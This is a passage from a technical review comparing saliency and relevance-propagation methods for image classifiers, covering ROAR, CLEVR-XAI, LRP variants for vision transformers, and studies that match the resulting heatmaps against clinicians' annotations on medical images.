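Hooker and colleagues then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to datasets of birds and food, training five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. The gradient map, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad measures their variance.

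These results need not contradict Guided Backpropagation's success on Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, which measures the original network's response. ROAR measures how much useful information remains for a new network. If an animal's face and fur both identify it, the original network may rely on the face, but a new network can learn to use the fur once the face is gone. A map that correctly highlights the face would then get a poor ROAR score. Replacing an object's edges with grey may also leave a grey outline that the new network can recognize, which would especially disadvantage Guided Backpropagation.

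ROAR also provides little evidence about whether a method ignores the class. Sixt and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation do equally badly on it, although only Guided Backpropagation ignores the class.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid both problems if they know in advance which part of an unaltered image the network needs. Arras, Osman and Samek created a benchmark for this in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. The benchmark contains 10,000 computer-generated images, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and about 140,000 questions about them. If the question is about the colour of the small cube, for example, the map should highlight that cube.

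The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Only the object shows its colour, so a network that reliably names the colour must use the object. The maps scored similarly on colour questions and on simple questions overall, which supports treating the object as the region the maps should highlight for all simple questions. This region may not be exactly right, because the network could also use shadows to recognize shapes.

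Arras and colleagues measured mass accuracy, the share of a map's total score that falls on the correct object. They also measured rank accuracy, which for an object covering 500 pixels is the share of the 500 highest-scored pixels that lie on it. The table gives averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last two columns show mass accuracy for objects larger than 1,000 pixels and for all the objects in the image together.

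| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass, large objects | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+, with zB in the first layer) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backpropagation (z+ throughout) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
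| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

LRP, using the same rules as DTD, did best. It also did best on complex questions that depended on a particular object, with a mass accuracy of 0.82, against 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.65 for Guided Backpropagation. Composite LRP at best matched the DTD rules when it used the ε rule only in the last three layers, and did worse when it used the rule in all the fully connected layers.

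Grad-CAM's low score is partly due to its coarse grid, since its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for large objects. Arras and colleagues also attribute the low score to the averaging of its gradients. Object size affected other comparisons too. For example, the gradient map had a lower mass accuracy than Guided Backpropagation overall, but a higher one for large objects.

The scores also depended on each method's settings. Arras and colleagues chose the best version of each method using the correct answers, which a user would not normally have. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with its originally recommended settings. Squaring the pixel scores generally gave the best mass accuracy. Squaring makes a map more concentrated. If two pixels score 3 and 1, the first has 75%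 of the total before squaring and 90% afterwards.

Arras and colleagues present the results as evidence against earlier criticism of Guided Backpropagation and LRP. They suggest that the collapse Sixt and colleagues found may mainly affect very deep networks, and that it did not harm the maps of their own 12-layer network. But Sixt and colleagues also found almost complete collapse under z+ in a six-layer network.

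A better explanation is that the question changes the network's later activations. After four convolutional layers, the network combines the image features with an encoding of the question and passes them to fully connected layers, so a question about the cube produces different activations there from a question about the sphere. The z+ shares depend on these activations, so the map can follow the question even if it does not depend on which answer is explained. The benchmark does not show whether the map would change if we explained "red" instead of "blue" for the same question. An ordinary image classifier receives no question, and choosing a different class to explain cannot change its activations.

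Arras and colleagues argue that class-sensitivity may be too much to expect from an ordinary classifier, because the classifier detects all the important features in an image before its last layer scores the classes. This is a reasonable explanation for why maps of a single object look alike, but it does not justify highlighting both animals when we ask why a network recognized a zebra beside an elephant.

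*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also uses images in which the relevant object is known. In one test, each image contained a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted the object each network needed and differed from those of a random network. Both methods therefore passed, and the paper concludes that the outcome of a randomization test depends on the task.

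Guided Backpropagation can succeed here even though it fails to distinguish classes within one network. The two networks learned different tasks, so their convolutional layers could learn to ignore different objects, whereas two classes in the same network share those layers.

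## What changes in vision transformers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks with ReLUs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, the model in most of the tests below, makes 196 tokens from a 14 by 14 grid of patches and adds a class token. The last layer computes the logits from the class token.

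Each block of the network has two parts. The first part, attention, gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens, using weights that a softmax computes from scores for how well pairs of tokens match. The second part is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. Before each part, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation.

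### Why the earlier methods do not carry over directly

Most ViTs use GELU in place of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it has no sharp switch between active and inactive neurons. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, so in a network without them it returns the ordinary gradient map. The method could be adapted to discard negative derivatives at each GELU, but Nie and colleagues' theorem does not cover that case.

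*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, tested the gradient and Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a ViT and CLIP. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and its image encoder here is also a ViT. On the ViT and CLIP, the two methods had identical scores on all four measures that hide or reveal pixels, and slightly different scores on the other two, which use random noise. On the ResNet-50, which has ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.368 and the gradient 0.187 when the highest-scored pixels were revealed first. The gradient ranks sixth overall on CLIP and Guided Backpropagation eighth, but that gap probably reflects only noise.

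Grad-CAM needs feature maps, so users drop the class token and arrange the remaining tokens in their original grid. Each embedding dimension then forms one feature map. The layer Grad-CAM is applied to must come before the last attention step, because after that step the logits depend only on the class token and the gradients at the other tokens are zero. Two weaknesses described earlier also get worse. Attention can bring information from anywhere in the image into any token, so a token's position is a poor guide to what activated it. The class token draws on the other tokens unequally, so their gradients differ and averaging them can misplace the scores.

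LRP's ordinary rules divide relevance among terms that add up to a neuron's total, so they don't directly cover a softmax, a product of two computed values or a division by the standard deviation. Hidden values can also be negative, which removes DTD's justification for the z+ rule.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used Gradient × Input to measure how badly conservation fails. Layer normalization is the worst case. Doubling all of a token's values also doubles their standard deviation, so the output hardly changes and the products of values and derivatives add up to almost nothing. The fraction of relevance that survives is

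1 − Var / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the values and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, about a millionth remains.

In attention, a token affects the output both as a term in the weighted average and by helping to set the weights. Ali and colleagues proved that this changes the total relevance by an amount that depends on the covariance between the tokens and their match scores. Some parts of the attention layer can therefore receive too much relevance and others too little.

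### Holding attention and normalization fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. Attention and layer normalization then become weighted sums, so the basic LRP rule applies.

Suppose attention gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values of 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5, so a relevance of 5 is split into 3 and 2. Now suppose a normalization layer receives the values 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so they become 1 and −1. If the logit is twice the first result, ordinary Gradient × Input gives both inputs a score of zero, because two different values always normalize to 1 and −1, and small changes to them don't affect the logit. If the standard deviation is held at 1, the scores are 3 and −1, which add up to the logit of 2.

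These rules conserve relevance through attention and normalization, although biases elsewhere still absorb some of it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that the early code applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the activation functions between them. The usual LRP rule for an activation function passes relevance through unchanged.

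Ali and colleagues tested the changes on text, molecules and handwritten digits divided into irregular patches, but not on a ViT. They started with a blank input, restored its features in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On one set of movie reviews, the score was 0.847 for Gradient × Input, 0.907 with only normalization fixed, and 0.908 with both changes, so fixing normalization accounted for nearly all the gain. On the digits, the score rose only from 0.942 to 0.948, even though the Gradient × Input totals had been almost anticorrelated with the network's output. Restoring conservation therefore doesn't always improve the ranking of features much.

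Holding attention fixed also means that the map shows how the network used the patches it attended to, but not why it attended to them. It may still be worth doing for better localization. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a localization score of 0.711 on ViT-B/16 with attention fixed and 0.624 with ordinary gradients passed through the attention block, though with settings chosen to maximize localization.

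### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the attention weights. When attention multiplies a weight by a value, each receives half of the product's relevance. If Aⱼᵢ is the weight that token j gives to token i, Vᵢₚ is the p-th value of token i, and Oⱼₚ is the resulting output, the weight receives

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ)

In the example above, the two values receive 1.5 and 1, and so do their weights. The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax. With xᵢ for a match score and sᵢ for the weight the softmax computes from it, the rule is

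R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σₖ R(sₖ))

Match scores of 1.1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The first score receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second receives 0. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would pull the average from 5 towards 4.

The rule for products conserves relevance, but the softmax here receives 2.5 and passes on −0.41. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias, because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They found that earlier rules forcing conservation at this step could be numerically unstable. They keep the fixed divisor for normalization and derive it from DTD.

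The maps were tested on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet photographs. Patches were removed starting with the most relevant, and the test was then repeated starting with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, and higher is better.

| Method | Score on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random ranking | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, applied to the last attention map | 0.27 |
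| Gradient × Input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| Fixed attention, with the ε rule | 2.53 |
| Fixed attention, with the γ rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, with the γ rule | 6.19 |

Most of the improvement came from the γ rule, which favours positive contributions. Replacing the ε rule with the γ rule added 3.53 to the fixed-attention score, while the new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues say that noise is pronounced in ViTs but not visible in large language models, so they use the γ rule only for ViTs. The attention rules mattered more in language models. For next-word prediction with LLaMa 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and fixed attention scored 7.85.

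LRP's developers co-wrote the paper, and the γ rule needs careful tuning. But the tuned fixed-attention version is a strong comparison, and it shows that the advantage on ViTs has little to do with attention.

### DynamicLRP

AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of each type of model. Lee and Millan Arias avoid this in DynamicLRP by defining rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 varied models. When an operation needs values that the software does not store for the gradient, DynamicLRP postpones the calculation until it can recover them from earlier in the network.

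Each operation is meant to conserve relevance. For an addition, the two inputs receive shares of the relevance in proportion to their absolute values. If a skip connection adds 4 to −3 and the sum has a relevance of 1, the shares are 0.57 and 0.43, whereas the basic rule would give 4 and −3. Using absolute values prevents the large scores of opposite sign that cause speckle, but it gives positive relevance to a term that lowered the sum.

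On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between the curves. Integrated Gradients scored 0.10, Gradient × Input −0.003 and a random ranking −0.02. These scores are on a different scale from those of Achtibat and colleagues. The paper is also inconsistent about which image dataset it used.

The tie is mainly evidence that the general software can reproduce a specialized method. Lee and Millan Arias imitated AttnLRP's settings but skipped the softmax, so relevance did not pass through the match scores. They set γ to 130 in the convolution that turns patches into tokens, making the rule there nearly z+, and to 0.001 in the linear layers, making it nearly the basic rule. Much of the speckle may therefore arise in the step from tokens to pixels, but they did not test the settings separately.

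### The Kowsar benchmark

Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop (2026), compares 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, including CT slices, retinal images, microscope slides, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. It tests no LRP method and uses no regions marked by clinicians. Its six measures cover the effect of hiding or revealing pixels, how well the scores predict the effect of noise, and how stable the maps are.

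Kowsar and colleagues' average ranks put SmoothGrad first on the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM first on the ViT and occlusion, which covers one square at a time, first on CLIP. They conclude that no method is best for every model. However, the exact ranks are unreliable. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout, so the average counts them twice. Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 is 2.67 in the main paper but 4.50 in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*.

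The raw scores are safer. The insertion score measures the network's confidence as the highest-scored pixels are revealed first, and the deletion score measures it as they are removed first. Revealing the best pixels first is the same as removing the worst first in reverse, provided the fill is the same. The difference between the scores is therefore roughly the area between the curves that the LRP studies used. These are the differences on ImageNet:

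| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients along random directions | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gradient map | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Occlusion | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

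The plain gradient barely beat the random-direction method, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound. Averaging over noisy copies helped on all three networks.

They suggest that Grad-CAM and other gradient methods do worse on CLIP because it is trained to match images with text instead of to separate classes. They describe the ViT and CLIP as sharing an architecture, but the supplement lists 16-pixel patches for the ViT and 32-pixel patches for CLIP, which gives CLIP a token grid of only 7 by 7. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training. For the medical images, the "ViT" is MedViT, which combines convolution with attention. Guided Backpropagation and the gradient gave different results there, so MedViT evidently contains ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to modify.

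The medical CLIP model was RobustMedCLIP, an adapted version of CLIP. On the eight medical datasets other than the coronal and sagittal CT slices, the insertion score minus the deletion score ranged from −0.11 to 0.07 for the gradient map and from −0.07 to 0.04 for Grad-CAM. A random ranking should give about zero, so neither method reliably found the pixels that mattered. Occlusion did slightly better, ranging from −0.01 to 0.11. Grad-CAM still ranked second overall on CLIP. On blood-cell images, for example, it had the highest insertion score, 0.627, but its deletion score was almost as high, at 0.608.

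These images were enlarged from smaller ones, and the benchmark excluded both chest X-ray datasets. *XBench* (2025) compared seven CLIP-style models, not heatmap methods, on chest X-rays. It found that the models located large, well-defined abnormalities better after medical pretraining but still did poorly on small or diffuse ones.

### Whether scatter and focus follow the same pattern

Part of the pattern from convolutional networks seems to hold in vision transformers (ViTs). Plain gradients again rank pixels poorly, and favouring positive contributions helps LRP. ViT heatmaps can also show a regular grid, because ViTs process the image in separate patches. *Playing the Network Backward* reduces this grid by averaging heatmaps over transformed copies of the image.

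The evidence on other methods conflicts. SmoothGrad clearly beat the plain gradient on Kowsar and colleagues' ViT but did no better than a random ranking in Achtibat and colleagues' test. Grad-CAM did best in the first study and poorly in the second. The two studies used different versions of Grad-CAM, and one scored pixels while the other removed whole patches, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves.

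The largest gap in the evidence is whether the heatmaps depend on the class being explained. In convolutional networks, positive-only rules did well on occlusion tests while producing nearly the same map for every class. The γ rule makes LRP more like these rules, and the main evidence for it in ViTs is again a test that removes patches. Such a test does not establish that a map depends on the class. Attention rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers without using the logit, so its map is the same for every class, yet it scored 1.31 in Achtibat and colleagues' test, above Gradient × Input's 0.80.

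## How the maps compare with clinicians' marks

Medical researchers either compare heatmaps with regions that specialists have outlined or ask clinicians to rate the heatmaps. Both approaches measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Grad-CAM or one of its variants came first in most of the comparisons that included one, while Guided Backpropagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition came first in others, which used images of the eye. The results differ partly because researchers turn maps into scores in different ways.

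### Threshold, lesion size and smoothing

To calculate a heatmap's IoU, researchers choose a threshold and count the pixels above it as marked.

Suppose a lesion is a square of 10 by 10 pixels. A coarse map shows a square blob 60 pixels wide, centred on the lesion, with scores that fall linearly from the centre to zero at the edge. If we keep the pixels with at least 50% of the top score, the marked region is 30 by 30 pixels. It contains the whole lesion, so the IoU is 100/900, or 0.11. With a threshold of 80%, the region shrinks to 12 by 12 pixels and the IoU rises to 0.69.

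A fine map might instead give full scores to the 36 pixels just inside the lesion's edge and zero to all others. Its IoU is 0.36 at both thresholds, which is higher than the coarse map's at 50% and lower at 80%. Smoothing that thickens the outline by one pixel on each side raises the IoU to 0.44, although the network and the method are the same. The table also includes a larger lesion of 30 by 30 pixels.

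| Map | Small lesion, 50% | Small lesion, 80% | Large lesion, 50% | Large lesion, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse blob | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Thin outline | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Thickened outline | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The best threshold for the coarse map is 80% for the small lesion and 50% for the large one, so no single threshold is best for both. The same position error also lowers IoU more for a small lesion. A map that matches the lesion's shape and size exactly but is shifted two pixels to the right has an IoU of 0.88 for the large lesion and 0.67 for the small one.

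The hit rate, as in the pointing game, checks only whether a map's highest point falls inside the clinicians' marked area. It needs no threshold, but it doesn't measure how much of the lesion the map covers or how much healthy tissue it highlights.

### Photographs of the retina

In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) measured overlap by grid cell instead of by pixel, so that they could compare coarse and fine maps on equal terms. They used 81 photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes, on which specialists had marked four types of lesion. They divided each photograph into a 10 by 10 grid, added up the heatmap's values in each cell, and picked the 15 cells with the highest totals. The heatmap's score was the share of these that were also among the 15 cells with the most marked tissue. A random map would score 0.15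 on average.

Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are an important early sign of the disease but made up only 1% of the marked pixels. Van Craenendonck and colleagues therefore gave each of those pixels about 47 times the weight of a pixel marked as bleeding.

Ten methods, tested on three networks trained to grade the disease, had average scores from 0.21 to 0.51. Grad-CAM was the highest-scoring method on VGG16 (0.51) and InceptionV3, and Guided Backpropagation was the highest-scoring on ResNet50. With most methods, VGG16 scored about 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the other networks, so the choice of network also had a substantial effect.

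The type of lesion also changed the ranking. Grad-CAM on VGG16 did best for bleeding and for hard exudates, which are fatty deposits. Guided Backpropagation on ResNet50 did best for microaneurysms, scoring 0.42, as we might expect because its maps are fine and microaneurysms are very small. SmoothGrad on ResNet50 did best for soft exudates, which are pale, fluffy patches, but scored only 0.29.

The researchers tuned some methods more than others. They tried Grad-CAM at every convolutional layer and LRP in 16 versions, then kept whichever best matched the specialists' marks on the 54 photographs used for the main results. On the other 27 photographs, Grad-CAM with VGG16 scored 0.48, so tuning explains little of its high score. They did not report the same check for the other combinations of method and network. The best LRP rule was α2β1 for VGG16, z+ for ResNet50 and the basic rule for InceptionV3.

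Even the best combination missed about half of the most heavily marked cells. Van Craenendonck and colleagues suggest that the networks may also have used changes in the blood vessels, which the specialists had not marked.

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, used the same 81 photographs but compared maps pixel by pixel. They tested 14 methods, not including Grad-CAM, on ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They trained five networks of each design to separate healthy from diseased retinas and averaged the five maps. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. The thickened outline around the small lesion in the earlier example has an IoU of 0.44 and a Dice score of 0.62. Their version of the Dice score uses the map's pixel scores directly,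 so it needs no threshold.

The raw maps were so sparse that people could hardly read them, so Ayhan and colleagues applied a formula that enlarges the highlighted areas. For each method and network, they tried 20 settings of the formula and chose the one that produced the closest match to the clinicians' marks. Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad then matched the marks equally well, and significantly better than the other 12 methods.

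The two methods' maps still looked quite different. Guided Backpropagation nearly always highlighted lesions, while SmoothGrad often highlighted blood vessels and found fewer lesions. The enlargement had made the smallest lesions too big in the maps. Ayhan and colleagues think this reduced Guided Backpropagation's lead, which would partly explain the tie.

Maps can also vary between networks of the same design. In one photograph, two of the five ResNet50 networks responded to a soft exudate and the other three did not, although all five correctly detected the disease. A specialist could therefore have judged the same heatmap method a success or a failure depending on which of the five networks it was applied to.

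### Cross-sections of the retina

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020), Singh, Balaji and colleagues asked clinicians to rate heatmaps of OCT scans, and Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) received the highest ratings. The researchers had trained an Inception-v3 network to recognize three retinal diseases and healthy eyes, with a test accuracy of 99.3%. Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists rated the maps from 13 methods for 60 scans, on a scale from 0 (no relevance) to 5 (full relevance). The researchers adjusted the ratings for how generously each clinician scored.

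Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) had the highest median rating, 3.85, and also ranked first for each of the three diseases. Guided Backpropagation was second overall with 3.29. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 3.23 or 3.26 depending on its settings. SmoothGrad scored 2.47, the gradient map 2.44 and occlusion 1.71. Grad-CAM was not rated.

The basic LRP rule, the ε rule and Gradient × Input all had a median of 2.50, as expected from methods that are nearly equivalent. DTD is also a form of LRP, but its median was 3.85, so a result for "LRP" means little unless the researchers name the rule.

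Part of the gap may come from how the maps looked. The DTD maps showed only positive scores, while the other LRP maps also showed negative ones in blue, and some clinicians found this blue noise distracting. They preferred DTD because it covered more of the diseased area, although they noted it mainly followed the boundaries. The clinicians also agreed only moderately with each other. The rank correlation between two clinicians' ratings was typically around 0.5, but slightly negative for two pairs.

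Ayhan and colleagues' OCT results suggest that DTD's advantage shrinks when the maps are processed more. They used 52 scans from patients with a form of macular degeneration in which fluid collects in or under the retina. An ophthalmologist had outlined the fluid. Guided Backpropagation did significantly better than seven methods, including SmoothGrad. DTD and five versions of LRP did as well as Guided Backpropagation.

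One of those five versions was the ε rule, which the clinicians in the other study rated far below DTD. Ayhan and colleagues took absolute values of its scores, which removed the distinction between red and blue, and then enlarged the highlighted areas. This is consistent with clinicians' dislike of speckle and negative scores, but the studies also used different diseases, networks and measures. Three experts in an earlier trial by Singh's group, which Ayhan and colleagues discuss, also preferred DTD, with Guided Backpropagation close behind.

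The heatmaps usually had high scores at the boundaries of large pockets of fluid and were empty in the interior. This lowers the overlap score even if the network can recognize the fluid from its boundary alone. Ayhan and colleagues also ran an occlusion test in which they began by hiding the areas the ophthalmologist had marked. The network's output for disease fell at first and then levelled off. It fell further when they hid pixels in order of their heatmap scores. The networks had apparently also used the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, which the ophthalmologist had not marked.

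### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray often shows several abnormalities at once, so a useful method must produce a different map for each. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) describes CheXlocalize, the largest comparison of such maps with clinicians' marks. Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and medical devices such as tubes. Another group of radiologists outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely radiologists agree.

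Saporta and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three network architectures, and LRP and three other methods on DenseNet121 only. They used an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and architecture. Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 generally did best. They set the thresholds with Otsu's method, which finds the value that best separates a map's scores into a high and a low group. The findings were similar when they instead chose thresholds to maximise IoU on separate images. Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking, as it did with the square lesions, but it evidently didn't do so here.

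Grad-CAM still did much worse than the second group of radiologists, with an IoU 26.6% lower on average and a hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower, and was generally larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. But for consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. Consolidation often has no sharp edge, so radiologists may outline it differently from one another, and a broad blob may be a reasonable compromise between their outlines.

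The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results for the same image. In one image, Grad-CAM's map of the fluid around a lung had an IoU of only 0.078 but counted as a hit. In another, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682, but the point the radiologist chose as most representative counted as a miss.

A network can also detect a finding well even when its heatmap locates the finding poorly. The networks were almost perfect at separating X-rays with medical devices from those without, but Grad-CAM's IoU for devices was only 0.163. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether such failures come from the network or the heatmap method.

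How well Grad-CAM matches clinicians' marks also depends on the network. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16, using 520 findings that radiologists had also located. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the finding's outline in 57.5% of cases on the DenseNet and 38.1% on the ViT, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The hit rate also varied by type of finding. On images from another hospital, the DenseNet's rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts but 48.7% for all findings together.

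*SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) used the CheXlocalize outlines to compare Grad-CAM, LRP, SHAP and LIME on a DenseNet-121. LIME hides different parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Grad-CAM had the most balanced IoU across the ten findings, but its best average, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.234.

In the examples shown, the LRP masks covered the whole image. Such a mask has an IoU equal to the share of the image that the finding occupies, so it can score fairly well on a large finding without locating it. LRP's best average IoU was 0.178, for a widened area around the heart, which is one of the larger findings.

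LRP nevertheless had the highest hit rate for five of the ten findings. For enlarged hearts, its hit rate was 70.6%, compared with 17.6% for Grad-CAM. Alam and colleagues attribute this to the size of the LRP masks. But if the hit rate depends only on the highest point, mask size should not matter, so the result remains unexplained.

The network used by Alam and colleagues is also a poor test of any heatmap method for some findings. It barely did better than guessing for consolidation and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), and we cannot expect a heatmap to locate a disease that the network does not recognize. Saporta and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by scoring only images in which the network had detected the finding. They reported a Grad-CAM hit rate of 35.7% for medical devices, while Alam and colleagues reported 3.7% with the same type of network.

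*Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu, 2026) compared 16 versions of LRP and DTD on a small network but did not test Grad-CAM. When the network separated pneumonia from healthy lungs, the ε rule's maps looked diffuse and noisy, but their IoU of 0.52 was close to the 0.55 to 0.57 for DTD and the positive-only rules. The α2β1 maps were speckled, but their IoU of 0.57 was among the best.

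These scores are weak evidence. Hathalia and colleagues drew the reference outlines themselves, and the outlines enclosed the whole lungs instead of the diseased areas. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels. The z+ and α1β0 rules should be the same, but they scored 0.67 and 0.64 on patients with COVID-19 and pneumonia, so differences of this size may come from the software.

The thresholding may also have favoured maps with negative scores. Hathalia and colleagues converted the heatmaps to greyscale and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1. If a map's scores run from −1 to 1, this kind of rescaling turns zero into 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 counts even blank pixels as marked. The flat rule, which ignores what the network has learned, gave the clearest result, scoring only 0.11.

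In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared Grad-CAM maps with where five radiologists had looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, the maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. The comparison did not treat each type of abnormality separately, so it shows that the maps covered areas of general interest, but not whether they differed from one disease to another.

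### Tissue slides and skin

Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, wanted a faster replacement for occlusion in a system that detects prostate cancer. They tested composite LRP, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM++ and CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on a VGG-16, using 87 biopsies from ten patients. To measure agreement with a pathologist's outlines, they calculated the share of each map's total score that fell inside them.

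Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM matched the outlines clearly better than composite LRP. All three CAM methods also did better than composite LRP and occlusion when the researchers removed the highest-scored pixels and measured the effect on the network. So composite LRP seems to have been worse at showing what the network used, as well as at matching the outlines. Krebs and colleagues replaced the usual γ rule with an αβ rule to make the LRP maps look sharper, and they did not report results for other rules.

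The researchers chose HiResCAM, which cut the time needed for all the slides from 3.3 days to two hours. One pathologist reviewed the HiResCAM and CAM maps and found that both highlighted known patterns of cancer, but HiResCAM produced many more false positives. This assessment did not fully match the numerical scores.

Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked 15 pathologists to rate five methods on slides of prostate cancer. The network estimated the Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer's growth pattern is. Grad-CAM++ ranked first in 65.9% of 44 evaluations of ten slides. Grad-CAM was usually second, followed by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient map. The pathologists also rated how precisely the methods marked the areas of interest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Grad-CAM++ scored 3.52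 and Guided Backpropagation 2.86, although Guided Backpropagation produces much finer detail.

An error in the study makes Grad-CAM's second place hard to interpret. The pathologists saw two heatmaps for each method, one for the chosen grade and one that combined all the grades. Grad-CAM's combined heatmap was inverted, so it highlighted the areas that should have scored lowest. Manz and colleagues take Grad-CAM's high rank as evidence that pathologists prefer methods that highlight broad regions. The pathologists may have relied on the other heatmap, which they preferred in 33 of the 44 evaluations. But the high rank could also mean that they were judging how the heatmaps looked more than which areas they highlighted.

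Grad-CAM also agreed with clinicians most often on photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) compared it with three related methods and LIME on 100 melanomas that the network had classified correctly. Two of the paper's authors, both dermatologists, graded each melanoma from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, irregular borders and variety of colour, then graded the features highlighted in each map. The two sets of grades agreed fully or partly 93.6% of the time for Grad-CAM and between 84.6% and 89.8% for the other methods.

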